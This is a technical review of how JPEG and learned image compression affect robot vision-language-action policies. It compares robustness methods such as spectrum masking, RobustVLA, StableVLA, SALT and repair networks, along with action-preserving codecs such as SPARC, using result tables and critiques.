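*JPEG Inspired Deep Learning* (2024) puts a JPEG-like layer in front of a classifier and trains its quantization steps together with the network. This improved results on six image datasets and made the classifiers more robust to attacks. The layer learns compression settings that suit the network, but a robot usually has to accept encoder settings chosen by someone else.

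### Mixed images and added waves

AugMix, which did nothing against worst-case JPEG distortions in the tests by Kang and colleagues, aims at ordinary corruptions. It sends copies of an image through several short chains of random operations, such as rotation or a reduction in the number of colours. It then averages the results with random weights and blends them with the original:

$$x_{\text{mix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_i w_i\, c_i(x)$$

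Here $c_i$ is a chain of operations, the weights $w_i$ add up to 1, and $m$ is a random number between 0 and 1. An extra loss term penalizes differences between the network's outputs for the original image and for two mixed versions. The method needs several passes through the network per training image but adds no computation after training. It excludes operations that resemble the standard test corruptions, so any benefit under JPEG has to come from training on other kinds of distortion.

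Fourier-basis augmentation adds a wave of random frequency and strength to each colour channel, similar to the waves used to make Fourier sensitivity maps. It takes little compute and leaves everything in the scene in place. But random waves lack the spatial pattern of JPEG's errors, so the method may help less than expected, as fog-like noise did with real fog.

Researchers have tested both methods mainly on image classifiers. AugMix poses a further problem for robots because some of its operations change where objects appear in the image.

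### When an augmentation makes the recorded action wrong

Mirroring training images is harmless when classifying photographs of cats, but it can mislead an agent because it can change which action is correct. *Spectrum Random Masking for Generalization in Image-based Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2022) explains this with an agent that swings up a pole by pushing a cart. If the recorded action was a push to the right, the correct push in the mirrored image is to the left, but the training data still contain the push to the right and the reward it earned. In the paper's tests, flipping and rotating the images made the agents worse, as did blanking out random patches, which can hide the pole.

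Their own method, Spectrum Random Masking, removes some spatial frequencies and leaves everything in its place. It works as follows:

1. With probability 0.5 for each batch of training frames, pick an inner radius $r_1$ between 0 and 0.5 and a slightly larger outer radius $r_2$. The default difference is at most 0.05. The radii measure distance from zero frequency, on a scale where the highest diagonal frequency is at 0.5.
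2. Apply the Fourier transform to each colour channel.
3. Build a mask $M$ that is 0 in the ring between the two radii and 1 elsewhere, and compute

$$\hat F(o) = M\cdot F(o) + (1-M)\cdot F(Z).$$

4. Apply the inverse transform to get the altered frame. Treat the next frame in the recording in the same way, and keep the recorded action and reward.

$F(o)$ is the transform of the observation. By default $Z$ is zero, which removes the ring, but it can also be random noise or another frame from the batch. If it is another frame, the algorithm is supposed to use that frame's action and reward when $r_2^2 - r_1^2$ exceeds 0.5. Both radii are at most 0.5, so the difference never exceeds 0.25 and the rule as published never applies.

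A ring of the default width can contain at most about a fifth of a square image's frequencies. Since the ring moves at random, the agent cannot rely on any one band. The method adds no parameters and needs no new recordings. It only requires a Fourier transform and its inverse for each altered frame.

Huang and colleagues added it to two existing training methods, DrQ and SVEA, on five simulated movement tasks. DrQ already shifts its training images slightly, and this version of SVEA blends its own with unrelated pictures. The table shows average scores, out of 1,000, in scenes the agents had not trained on.

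| Test scenes | DrQ | DrQ with masking | SVEA | SVEA with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly changed colours | 876 | 935 | 929 | 942 |
| Strongly changed colours | 603 | 833 | 889 | 911 |
| Easier video backgrounds | 578 | 754 | 848 | 896 |
| Harder video backgrounds | 139 | 227 | 468 | 581 |

The width of the ring made little difference in the original scenes. None of the tests involved compression, and masking is at best a rough approximation of it. A mask removes an entire frequency band from the whole image, including strong components that JPEG would keep, and it adds no block edges. An agent that copes without any one band might well lose less performance when JPEG removes fine detail, but that needs testing.

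### Training on the most harmful disturbance

Designers preparing a policy for many disturbances must choose how often to train on each. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sets these frequencies during training. Its main test policy, π0, generates actions by *flow matching*. The policy starts from random numbers and moves them step by step towards an action, using a network trained to predict the direction of each step. The training loss is the squared error in that direction.

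For each disturbance $i$, the method tracks the average amount $r_i$ by which it raises the loss above the loss on clean input. At training step $n$ it picks the disturbance with the highest value of

$$r_i + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_i}},$$

where $n_i$ counts how often it has used that disturbance and $\alpha$ is 1. The square root favours disturbances it has rarely tried. Suppose that JPEG were one of the options, and that after 100 steps noise had raised the loss by 0.5 over 60 uses and JPEG by 0.2 over 5 uses. The values would be 0.5 + 0.28 = 0.78 for noise and 0.2 + 0.96 = 1.16 for JPEG, so the next step would use JPEG. (The published method also rescales the increases to keep them stable.)

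The policy then trains to produce the recorded action despite the disturbance. The method also adds worst-case errors to the recorded actions and, as a form of adversarial training, worst-case pixel noise of up to 8 levels. All of this slows training, but the finished policy runs about as fast as before.

The table shows success rates on LIBERO for the six disturbances of the camera image. The middle column is for a policy trained on randomly chosen input disturbances.

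| Disturbance | π0 | Random choice | RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 94.8% | 95.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 51.4% | 64.1% | 93.8% |
| Dead pixels | 20.8% | 54.5% | 93.8% |
| Mild blur | 93.7% | 88.7% | 95.5% |
| Colour changes | 61.7% | 54.0% | 69.5% |
| Rotation | 73.3% | 85.9% | 94.4% |
| Shift | 74.6% | 72.3% | 92.7% |

Over all 17 disturbances, which also affect instructions, movements and surroundings, the average rose from 62.6% to 76.6%. Random choice scored 61.8%, slightly below no augmentation. This suggests that more variety does not always help, although the random version also lacked the worst-case noise.

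None of the 17 disturbances is JPEG compression, and the policy had trained on many of them. Under one that the paper identifies as new to the policy, an outside force pushing on the arm, performance improved only from 37.1% to 40.8%. The large gains therefore show what happens when designers anticipate a disturbance. They support adding JPEG to the training set, but they are a poor guide to how a policy would handle JPEG without that training.

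If someone did add JPEG, they would need to choose the lowest quality setting carefully. A disturbance that destroys necessary information keeps raising the loss however long the policy trains on it, so the selection rule might keep choosing it and waste training time. Low loss on a single decision also doesn't guarantee success in the task. *STRONG-VLA* (2026), another method that trains on disturbed inputs, stresses that early errors accumulate, so researchers should judge robustness by completed tasks. In a pilot study, Guo, Wu and colleagues found a correlation of −0.95 between loss and task success, but they did not test JPEG.

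### Filtering inside the network

Fu and colleagues argue that nobody can put every possible disturbance in the training data. Their StableVLA instead changes the *projector*, the part of a VLA that passes the vision encoder's output to the language model. They found signs that much of the harm from noisy images arises there. The encoder describes each patch of the image with a list of numbers. The same position in every list forms a *channel*, which might respond to metal or vertical edges, for example.

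They start from the *information bottleneck*, the idea that a good summary discards as much of its input as possible while keeping what the task requires:

$$\min\; I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Z;S)$$

$I$ measures the information two quantities share. $X$ is the encoder's output, $Z$ is the summary, $S$ is the information needed to choose the action, and $\beta$ sets the balance. A filter that compares channels with one another can be derived under simplifying assumptions.

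The filter divides the channels into groups. For each group, with one row of $X$ per patch and one column per channel, it computes

$$G = (XW_q)^\top X, \qquad A = \sigma(\tau G), \qquad Z = V A.$$

An entry of $G$ is large if two channels tend to be active in the same patches. The function $\sigma$ maps every entry to a value between 0 and 1, which gives the gate $A$. $V$ is a transformed copy of $X$, and the gate controls how much each channel of $V$ contributes to the output. Training sets $W_q$, $\tau$ and the transformation that produces $V$. The gate is meant to let channels that describe the same object reinforce one another and to remove channels full of noise, which match no other channel.

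The formula does not quite guarantee this, as a small example shows. Suppose $W_q$ leaves $X$ unchanged and $\tau = 1$. Over four patches, two channels that respond to a cup have the values (2, 2, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0), and a noise channel has the values (1, −1, 1, −1). The dot product of the two cup channels is 4, which gives a gate of 0.98. The noise channel's dot product with each cup channel is 0, but $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5, so half of the noise gets through. The derivation in the paper subtracts a threshold that would fix this, but the final formula omits it. Training may still produce a $W_q$ that makes such products negative.

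The filter also loses fine detail, so StableVLA keeps an ordinary projector beside it:

$$Z = \text{MLP}(X) + \tanh(\lambda)\cdot\text{filter}(X)$$

The MLP is a small standard network. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the filtered path has a weight of 0.29. For most tasks, training randomly switches off the ordinary path 30–40% of the time so that the policy learns to use the filtered one. For LIBERO-Long, which requires precise placement, the ordinary path stays on throughout training.

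The filter adds fewer than 10 million parameters, and training uses mild cropping and colour changes but no corrupted images. However, to add the filter to a finished policy, the developer has to align the new projector with the language model and then retrain the policy on robot data.

StableVLA achieved an average success rate of 79.1% under all corruptions, compared with 58.5% for the baseline, VLA-Adapter, over the four LIBERO suites and three severities. For JPEG alone, its lead was 1.6 points, at about 94% compared with 92%. The table gives StableVLA's lead over the baseline, in percentage points for LIBERO and in completed tasks for CALVIN.

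| Tasks | JPEG, severity 3 | JPEG, severity 4 | JPEG, severity 5 | All corruptions, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | −2.8 | −1.6 | −4.2 | +23.5 |
| LIBERO-Object | +0.2 | 0.0 | −1.4 | +40.9 |
| LIBERO-Goal | +9.4 | +13.0 | +15.2 | +24.6 |
| LIBERO-Long | −1.0 | 0.0 | −7.6 | +19.1 |
| CALVIN | +0.99 | +1.28 | +0.97 | +0.07 |

Excluding LIBERO-Goal, StableVLA scores about 2 points lower than the baseline under JPEG compression on LIBERO. The gain on LIBERO-Goal has little to do with JPEG specifically, because the baseline was fragile there in general and lost almost 8 points when the images were brightened. With 500 episodes per policy, chance alone would rarely produce a gap as large as the 7.6 points on LIBERO-Long at severity 5, although another training run might.

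The results on CALVIN were the reverse. StableVLA hardly improved on the baseline when averaged over all corruptions at severity 5, partly because it did worse under frost and snow. Under JPEG, however, it completed about one more task than the baseline at every severity. Average robustness can therefore overstate or understate how well a policy will handle a compressed camera stream.

One possible reason for the mixed results is that JPEG's errors depend on the image's content, unlike independent noise. Ripples follow the edges of objects, so the channels they disturb may look closely related to the objects, and the filter would let them pass. The ordinary path may also contribute, because it carries errors along with fine detail. On LIBERO-Long at severity 5, a version with only the filtered path succeeded in 84.6% of episodes, better than both the full StableVLA and the baseline. But on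 LIBERO-Spatial it succeeded in only 89.6%, the worst of the three, so the ordinary path can't be the whole explanation.

### Adapting while the robot works

SALT, the method in *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution*, changes the policy in the middle of an episode. It uses movements left over from action chunking. SmolVLA, one of the two policies tested, plans 50 movements at a time but carries out only 8 before it plans again. The other 42 are normally discarded. If the image suddenly deteriorates, these leftover movements still come from a plan based on a clean frame, and they cover the same period as the start of the new plan.

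A *gate* decides when to begin. At each new plan, it compares the encoder's description of every image patch with the previous one:

$$d_i = 1 - \frac{\langle F_{t-1,i},\, F_{t,i}\rangle}{\|F_{t-1,i}\|\,\|F_{t,i}\|}$$

$F_{t,i}$ is the description of patch $i$ at plan $t$, and $d_i$ is 0 if the direction of $F_{t,i}$ has not changed. The gate rescales each change by what is normal for that patch, averages the results and compares the average with a threshold. Twenty ordinary episodes are enough to set the threshold. Once the gate opens, it stays open until the episode ends.

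SALT then trains the policy to reproduce the leftover plan $Y$ from the damaged image. It mixes the plan with random noise $\epsilon$ and minimizes the flow-matching error:

$$X_\tau = (1-\tau)Y + \tau\epsilon, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau,\epsilon}\,\big\|v(X_\tau, \tau, o_t) - (\epsilon - Y)\big\|^2$$

Here $\tau$ is a random number between 0 and 1, $o_t$ is the current observation and $v$ is the direction the network predicts. The formula leaves out the robot's joint readings and the instruction, and the loss covers only the 42 overlapping movements. SALT takes five gradient steps on 2,560 scaling factors, each of which can change by about 15%, and leaves the rest of SmolVLA unchanged. The adjusted policy makes a new plan, the robot carries out its first 8 movements, and the remaining movements become the next target.

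The tests used LIBERO-10, with severe damage that began between 30% and 70% of the way through an episode. Each rate below comes from 200 episodes.

| Damage | SmolVLA | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.5 → 70.5% | 81.5 → 82.0% |
| Motion blur | 63.0 → 68.5% | 76.5 → 78.5% |
| Gaussian blur | 25.0 → 43.0% | 46.0 → 55.5% |
| Zoom blur | 29.0 → 42.0% | 53.0 → 63.5% |
| Glass blur | 56.5 → 58.5% | 40.0 → 54.0% |
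| Fog | 46.0 → 54.0% | 78.0 → 78.5% |
| Average of the five | 43.9 → 53.2% | 58.7 → 66.0% |

On a real robot arm, SALT raised a score for partial progress from 0.46 to 0.61 under digital blur and fog, and from 0.51 to 0.62 when someone switched off the lights or covered a camera with mesh.

None of these tests included JPEG, and SALT probably would not help with constant JPEG quality, because most compressed camera streams are compressed from the first frame. When the test images were damaged from the first frame, success barely changed, from 32.5% to 32.9%, because no leftover plan came from a clean image.

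SALT fits better where image quality drops during a task, such as when a wireless link weakens or fast motion forces a video encoder to round more coarsely. A version that updated at every plan raised SmolVLA's success rate from 37.6% to 46.0% when damage grew gradually, and from 57.2% to 64.9% when it came and went. The gated version might not react to a moderate drop in quality, since on GR00T the gate missed most episodes with motion blur or fog.

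On a very fast graphics processor, SmolVLA normally takes 135 milliseconds to produce a plan, but 559 milliseconds when it updates, and the robot has to wait. Frames must reach the POSTECH arm within a third of a second. A robot that compresses its images to avoid late frames could lose more time to adaptation than compression saves.

### Repairing frames before the policy receives them

An artifact-removal network tries to restore the original frame from a compressed one, so the policy can stay unchanged. Its training pairs are easy to make by compressing clean images. Ehrlich, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing and Mitigating JPEG Compression Defects in Deep Learning*, measured a significant loss in performance from heavy compression across a range of vision tasks. They tested several remedies, including a new one based on artifact correction that needs no labelled images.

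Such a network can remove blocks and ripples that a policy isn't used to, but it cannot recover information that is no longer in the frame. It fills the gap with whatever was likely in its training data. Like a learned codec trained for realism, it may produce a crisp but wrong digit on a label, and neither the policy nor a person watching would have any warning.

The closest test on robots is *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs*, which puts a repair network in front of π0.5 or SmolVLA. The network trains on three losses:

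$$\mathcal{L} = 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pixel}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{structure}} + 0.05\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{realism}}$$

The pixel loss is the average absolute error, and the structure loss compares local brightness and contrast. The realism loss uses a second network that classifies frames as repaired or real. Its small weight keeps the repairs close to the original picture. Training for LIBERO-10 took about 32 hours on one graphics processor.

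| Damage, LIBERO-10 | π0.5 | π0.5 with repair | SmolVLA | SmolVLA with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 89% | 43% | 33% |
| Black lines over half the image | 2% | 87% | 0% | 3% |
| Black square in the centre | 65% | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Gaussian noise | 87% | 79% | 13% | 4% |

The paper lists the change from 87% to 79% under noise as a recovery, but it is a drop of 8 points. SmolVLA also lost 10 points on clean frames, which suggests that repairing images leaves unfamiliar traces in them.

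The result for the black square shows how invented detail can help in a test but might fail elsewhere. The square hid the centre of the image, but the network could fill it in from familiar scenes because its training frames came from one successful episode of each of the same ten tasks, with the same kinds of damage. In a new kitchen, it might add a cup that isn't there.

The repair takes 10 to 50 milliseconds per frame. In that time, an arm that makes 30 movements a second would complete between about a third of a movement and one and a half movements. This delay is acceptable for a policy that plans ten movements at a time. The paper suggests running the repair only when the system detects damage, which would leave clean frames unprocessed. JPEG compression is easier to detect than dirt on a lens because the software can check the quantization tables in the file, but the paper did not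 test JPEG.

### Clean performance and damage outside the training data

| Method | Clean performance | Damage absent from training | Added delay | JPEG tested on agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum Random Masking | Little change | Better with new colours and backgrounds | None | No |
| RobustVLA | 96.0 → 95.5% | 37.1 → 40.8% with an outside force | None | No |
| StableVLA | 96.2 → 96.7% on LIBERO | 58.5 → 79.1% on LIBERO | Probably negligible | Yes, with mixed results |
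| SALT | Within 1 point | +9.3 and +7.3 points on average | Over 400 ms per update | No |
| Repair network | −1 point for π0.5, −10 for SmolVLA | Not tested | 10–50 ms | No |

The gains in the third column are not comparable because the policies, tasks and kinds of damage differ. Performance on clean inputs is easier to compare, and the repair network poses the greatest risk to it when the policy is small.

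Among the other methods, the averages over corruptions for RobustVLA, SALT and *La-JEPA* are the least informative about compression because they exclude JPEG. In the averages that include it, JPEG is usually one of 18 or 19 corruptions. A method that lowered success by 10 points under JPEG and raised it by 5 points under each of 17 other corruptions would still show an average gain of 4.2 points.

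None of these robot studies compares its method with a policy trained on JPEG frames of random quality. Such training takes the fewest resources and adds no delay, so it is not yet clear that the more elaborate methods are worth the extra resources for handling compression.

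## Codecs designed to preserve an agent's actions

A policy trained on compressed frames can use only the detail the encoder keeps. A designer who controls both ends of the link can instead train the codec to keep the detail that affects the robot's movements. Kim and colleagues did this for the POSTECH arm with a codec called SPARC, short for "spatially adaptive rate control". SPARC can work with less than a tenth of the bits of JPEG at quality 95, but it takes about 250 times as long to encode and decode a frame, so it is useful mainly on slow or crowded links.

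### Measuring error in the action

An ordinary learned codec, as explained earlier, balances the image error $D$ against the number of bits $R$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D(x,\hat x) + \lambda R(y)\big]$$

Here $y$ is the array of numbers that the codec sends. Because $\lambda$ now multiplies the number of bits, a larger $\lambda$ gives smaller files. Such a codec uses many bits on the grain of a wooden table, because losing the grain would increase $D$, even if the grain has no effect on where the gripper should go.

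Kim and colleagues replace the image error with an error in the action:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(\hat a_t, a_t^*) + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{K} -\log_2 p(y_{t,i})\Big]$$

At step $t$, $a_t^*$ is the demonstrator's recorded action and $\hat a_t$ is the action the policy chooses from the decoded images. $\ell$ is the loss used to train the policy. The second term adds up the bits for all $K$ cameras, so the codec can use more bits for a useful view and fewer for another. The codec should send as few bits as possible while the policy still moves as the demonstrator did.

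Under this objective, the codec is trained on frames from recorded episodes, which include few situations that follow a mistake. The same gap makes behavior cloning fragile in a closed loop.

### Earlier codecs for machines

Engineers were adapting compression to neural networks before VLAs existed. In *DeepN-JPEG*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) redesigned JPEG's quantization table. They measured how much each DCT coefficient varied across ImageNet photographs and gave the most variable coefficients the smallest quantization steps, reasoning that networks learn most from them. This compressed images about 3.5 times as much as ordinary JPEG at the same classification accuracy. However, *Optimizing JPEG Quantization for Classification Networks* (2020) points out that Liu and colleagues tuned and tested the table on the same dataset.

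The video standards group MPEG has nearly finished a standard called Video Coding for Machines, which it began in 2019 according to *Recent Advances of End-to-End Video Coding Technologies for AVS Standard Development* (2026). The standard adds processing before and after a conventional video codec to suit automatic analysis, according to SIGMM Records' *MPEG Column*. *When MLLMs Meet Compression Distortion* describes a codec for multimodal language models that uses up to 36% fewer bits for the same performance.

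Codecs that score better on image quality and segmentation do not necessarily help robots more. In *Embodied Image Compression*, Li, Qing and colleagues (2025) tested ten codecs with three VLAs in 100 simulated scenes, at 0.015 to 0.1 bits per pixel. The newest learned codecs scored best on image quality and segmentation, but the robots succeeded more often with older learned codecs. One of the newest also did worse on a real robot arm.

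JPEG did worst, but it is poorly suited to bitrates this low. A 256-by-256 frame at 0.015 bits per pixel has 123 bytes, while the tables and headers of a colour JPEG file alone usually take about 600. When a codec could not reach the target size at its lowest quality, the benchmark shrank the image before compressing it.

The robot policies tested by Li, Qing and colleagues lost much of their performance before the bitrate fell to around 0.04 bits per pixel, where success drops steeply. In their table, π0.5 lost more between uncompressed images and the upper end of the bitrate range (52.3%) than between the upper and lower ends (25.0%). This conflicts with their description of robots as nearly indifferent to light compression until that steep drop.

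### How SPARC sends a frame

SPARC starts from MS-ILLM, the generative codec that did well on photographs and badly on text in the tests of vision-language models. It handles each camera's frame as follows:

1. The encoder turns the frame into a grid of numbers, the *latent*, and a much smaller summary, the *hyper-latent*. The hyper-latent lets both ends estimate how likely each value in the latent is, which entropy coding requires.
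2. A small network, the *temporal mask selector*, examines features derived from the hyper-latents of this frame and the previous one. It marks each entry of the latent to keep or drop.
3. The robot sends the hyper-latent and the kept entries, but not the mask.
4. The server runs the same selector on the hyper-latent and its own stored features, which gives it the same mask. It puts zeros in the dropped positions and decodes the image.

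Rebuilding the mask saves bits, but only works if the robot and the server compute exactly the same mask. A lost frame could leave them with different histories, and a small arithmetic difference between their processors could change an entry from keep to drop. But in a simulated test that dropped 30% of frames, the success rate fell only from 57.2% to 52.3%.

Training adjusts the selector and the decoder but leaves MS-ILLM's encoder and the policy unchanged. Adapting the decoder was essential, since a version with a trainable encoder and a frozen decoder failed every episode.

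### Protecting rare patterns

An entry with estimated probability $p$ takes $b = -\log_2 p$ bits to encode. A value expected half the time takes 1 bit, and one expected once in 4,096 times takes 12. If training simply penalizes the total number of bits, the easiest way to reduce it is to drop the most surprising entries. But a surprising entry may show something the robot needs, such as a gripper at an unusual angle.

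Kim and colleagues therefore use a *tilted rate loss*, which raises each cost to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} m_j b_j^{\alpha}\right)\frac{\sum_j b_j}{\sum_j b_j^{\alpha}}$$

The mask value $m_j$ is 1 for a kept entry and 0 for a dropped one, and the fraction on the right keeps the overall scale unchanged. Suppose four entries take 1, 1, 2 and 12 bits. Dropping the last one removes 75% of the penalty with $\alpha = 1$, 45% with $\alpha = 0.4$, and 25% with $\alpha = 0$, the same as any other entry. Lowering $\alpha$ therefore gives the action loss more influence over which entries are dropped.

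At ordinary bitrates the benefit is small. On simulated kitchen tasks, $\alpha = 0.4$ gave 57.2% success at 0.053 bits per pixel, compared with 55.8% at 0.055 for $\alpha = 1$. The choice of $\alpha$ matters more when training strongly favors small files. In that case, values of 0.4 and below still gave about 15% success at 0.015 bits per pixel, while values of 0.6 and above produced even smaller files but almost no success.

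### Bits saved and tasks completed

The table shows how many fewer bits SPARC needed than MS-ILLM for the same success rate, averaged over the range both codecs covered. RoboCasa365 consists of kitchen tasks, and VLABench is another simulated benchmark.

| Benchmark | Policy | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa365 | π0 | 70.4% |
| RoboCasa365 | π0.5 | 43.2% |
| RoboCasa365 | GR00T N1.6 | 24.0% |
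| LIBERO | π0.5 | 18.7% |
| VLABench | π0.5 | 17.2% |

To check that the learned mask matters, Kim and colleagues swapped in other masks that also kept two thirds of the entries. These are the results for π0.5 on RoboCasa365:

| Mask | Bits per pixel | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, with the previous frame | 0.053 | 57.2% |
| Learned, current frame only | 0.053 | 54.4% |
| Entries with the widest predicted spread | 0.054 | 10.9% |
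| Random | 0.042 | 0.6% |
| Fixed, evenly spaced pattern | 0.041 | 0.1% |

The contrast overstates the value of choosing the right entries, because the decoder was trained only with the learned mask. The other masks produced patterns of zeros that were absent from its training. A fairer test would retrain the decoder for each mask.

An occlusion test gives better evidence, because it also used uncompressed frames. Hiding the 30% of the picture that SPARC gave the most bits cut the success rate from 41% to 2%, while hiding a random 30% cut it only to about 35%. SPARC seems to find the regions the policy needs.

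In that test, the policy succeeded in 57% of episodes with SPARC's frames but only 41% with uncompressed frames, even though compression cannot add information about the scene. SPARC's decoder, which has 156 million parameters, probably learned from the demonstrations to produce images that steer the frozen policy towards better actions. Chudoba and colleagues' optimized images helped multimodal models in a similar way.

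Part of SPARC's lead over MS-ILLM may therefore come from extra training on robot data rather than better use of bits. Kim and colleagues partly addressed this by training MS-ILLM's decoder on the action loss without a mask, but SPARC still did better at low bitrates. They did not give the policy itself the same amount of extra training.

On the real arm, the policy failed the first stage of the two pick-and-place tasks in 2 of 80 attempts with SPARC and 31 of 80 with MS-ILLM. It never failed that stage with uncompressed images. Stacking cups was harder because the gripper has to line up one rim with another. At SPARC's lowest bitrate, the policy failed the first stage of cup stacking in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 1 of 20 across the two pick-and-place tasks.

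### When fewer bits save time

SPARC takes about 125 milliseconds to encode and decode a frame, with the encoder running on a laptop processor, while JPEG takes 0.5 milliseconds. The table gives the total time for one camera, with JPEG at quality 95 and SPARC at 0.15 bits per pixel. A frame has to arrive within 333 milliseconds.

| Link speed | JPEG | SPARC |
|---|---|---|
| 250 kilobits per second | Too late | 158 ms |
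| 500 kilobits per second | 447 ms (too late) | 140 ms |
| 750 kilobits per second | 206 ms | 135 ms |
| 1 megabit per second | 134 ms | 132 ms |
| 2 megabits per second | 56 ms | 129 ms |

JPEG is faster than SPARC above roughly one megabit per second, but SPARC is faster when many cameras share a fast link. On a 100-megabit link, JPEG's delay grows out of control beyond 347 streams, while SPARC's barely changes even with 4,096 streams.

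JPEG's failure at 500 kilobits per second is less clear than the table suggests. A 256-by-256 frame at 1.9 bits per pixel has about 124,500 bits, which take 249 milliseconds to send at this speed. The published time of 447 milliseconds must include another delay, perhaps from frames waiting in a queue. Without that delay, JPEG would meet the deadline at 500 kilobits per second but still miss it at 250.

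A more important limitation is that Kim and colleagues timed JPEG only at quality 95. Ignoring queues, a JPEG file of 1.07 bits per pixel would arrive as quickly as SPARC's frame at 500 kilobits per second, as would a file of 0.6 bits per pixel at 250 kilobits per second. π0.5 lost under two points on LIBERO at a JPEG quality of about 7, so lowering the quality might be enough for some tasks and is worth trying before a learned codec.

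The POSTECH arm also has three cameras. If the laptop encoded their frames one after another with SPARC, encoding alone would take about 319 milliseconds, nearly all the available time. Sending three JPEG frames over a one-megabit link would take about as long. A small graphics processor on the robot would speed up SPARC's encoding, and a lower quality setting would make the JPEG frames faster to send.

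On simulated links, SPARC's success rate was 49–51% at every speed from 50 to 500 kilobits per second, compared with 57.2% without network limits. Since the drop hardly depended on speed, it probably came from a fixed delay such as coding time. Adding a 500-millisecond round trip lowered success to 39.9%.

### Predicting the picture from the robot's movements

A codec can preserve actions without being trained on them. *Kinematic Hypothesis Context* (Lu, 2026) uses the joint angles that a robot already reports to the server. From these angles, the robot and the server both calculate how the arm and the wrist camera have moved since the last decoded frame. They then use that frame to make several candidate predictions of the new one. A neural codec combines these with the image history, and the robot sends what they fail to predict.

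Lu then measured how much compression changed a fixed policy's actions. The table shows the change in bits relative to four other codecs. PSNR, described earlier, measures average pixel error.

| Compared with | At equal PSNR | At equal action error |
|---|---|---|
| x264 (H.264) | −59.6% | −52.4% |
| SVT-AV1 (AV1) | −45.6% | −56.2% |
| DCVC-RT, a learned video codec | +0.1% | −30.1% |
| VTM-23 (H.266) | +16.1% | −5.1% |

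VTM-23 has lower pixel error than the other codec but slightly higher action error, so a designer who chooses a robot's codec by PSNR could easily pick the wrong one.

In simulations that ignored delay, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 72.6% of episodes with two camera streams compressed to a total of 6 kilobits per second, compared with 49.0% for a matching codec without the joint information. But when Lu included the real delays and made the robot wait for each reply before requesting the next, success fell below 2% for every codec tested. Each round took 521 to 651 milliseconds, but each plan contained only 400 milliseconds of movement, so the arm kept running out of instructions. Longer plans or requesting the next plan early could fix this, but improving the image could not.

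### How much a policy tolerates

*Just noticeable difference* is a term from the study of perception for the smallest change that a person can detect. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Just Noticeable Difference Modeling for Token Compression in Vision-Language-Action Models*, apply the idea to *visual tokens*, the lists of numbers that a VLA's vision encoder produces for the image patches. Their measure, Action-JND, is the largest change to the tokens that leaves the action nearly the same:

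$$\max_{\Delta}\ M(\Delta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\text{act}}\big(\pi(F,l),\,\pi(F+\Delta,l)\big) \le \epsilon$$

$F$ holds the tokens, $l$ is the instruction, $M$ is the size of the change $\Delta$, and $D_{\text{act}}$ is the resulting difference in the action. A Carlini-Wagner-style adversarial attack solves the reverse problem of finding the smallest change that alters the action.

Li, Zhao and colleagues train a small network to estimate this tolerance for each token. The policy can then drop the most tolerant tokens or reuse their calculations from the previous step. The table shows OpenVLA's average success on LIBERO when it drops tokens. The comparison method chooses tokens by how little their patches have changed and how little attention the model gives them.

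| Tokens dropped | Action-JND | Comparison method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.4% | 66.4% |
| 50% | 68.0% | 66.6% |
| 75% | 60.9% | 57.9% |
| 87.5% | 42.0% | 30.4% |

Dropping 87.5% of the tokens reduced the time to choose an action from 53 to 30 milliseconds. It saved no bandwidth, because the server has to receive the whole image before it can compute the tokens. Dropping tokens would reduce bandwidth only if the robot ran the vision encoder itself and sent the results. MPEG is developing a separate standard for that arrangement, called Feature Coding for Machines.

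An image codec might also use a tolerance map to choose where to save bits, but the map would not guarantee that every compression error within its tolerances is harmless. The search looks for a large harmless change, and a different change of the same size could do much more damage. In the earlier linear example, brightening two pixels with opposite weights by the same amount leaves the score unchanged, but brightening one and darkening the other changes it. The tolerance scores still work well for ranking tokens.

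### Risks of a specialized codec

A codec trained for one policy may work less well with another. When used with π0, SPARC trained on π0.5 beat MS-ILLM but did worse than SPARC trained on π0. These two policies are closely related, so this is an easy test of transfer. In the experiments by Li, Qing and colleagues, π0.5 did better than OpenVLA on uncompressed images but worse on compressed ones, which suggests that policies can depend on quite different details. Updating the policy may therefore require retraining and testing the codec.

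Lu's codec depends on the robot's body and camera calibration. When tested without retraining on recordings from a second type of arm, it needed 25% to 40% more bits than the version without joint information.

More seriously, the codec may drop something that matters for safety. If no demonstration includes a person's hand reaching across the table, training doesn't reward SPARC for using bits to encode one. The tilted rate loss reduces the penalty for encoding rare patterns, but SPARC learns to keep them only if dropping them increases the action loss. The mask selector also doesn't receive the instruction, so it cannot favour the object that the user asked for. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that masking could remove critical details and suggest hardware locks against unexpected movements. A collision sensor that doesn't rely on the compressed stream would serve the same purpose.

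People who supervise the robot through the decoded video also cannot rely on it to show the scene accurately. SPARC's images scored worse than MS-ILLM's on three measures of visual quality, and its decoder learned to produce images that lead to the right action rather than images that match the scene. An investigator who wants to know what was on the table before an accident would need a separate recording.

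At very low bitrates, a generative decoder also has to fill in more missing detail. SPARC's success rate on RoboCasa365 fell from 57.2% at 0.053 bits per pixel to 14.4% at 0.015. On the real arm, the policy stacked a cup on the wrong cup in one episode at 0.127 bits per pixel, though compression may not have caused the mistake. A system that automatically lowers the bitrate as its link weakens could reach such low bitrates without visible blocks or blur to warn the operator.
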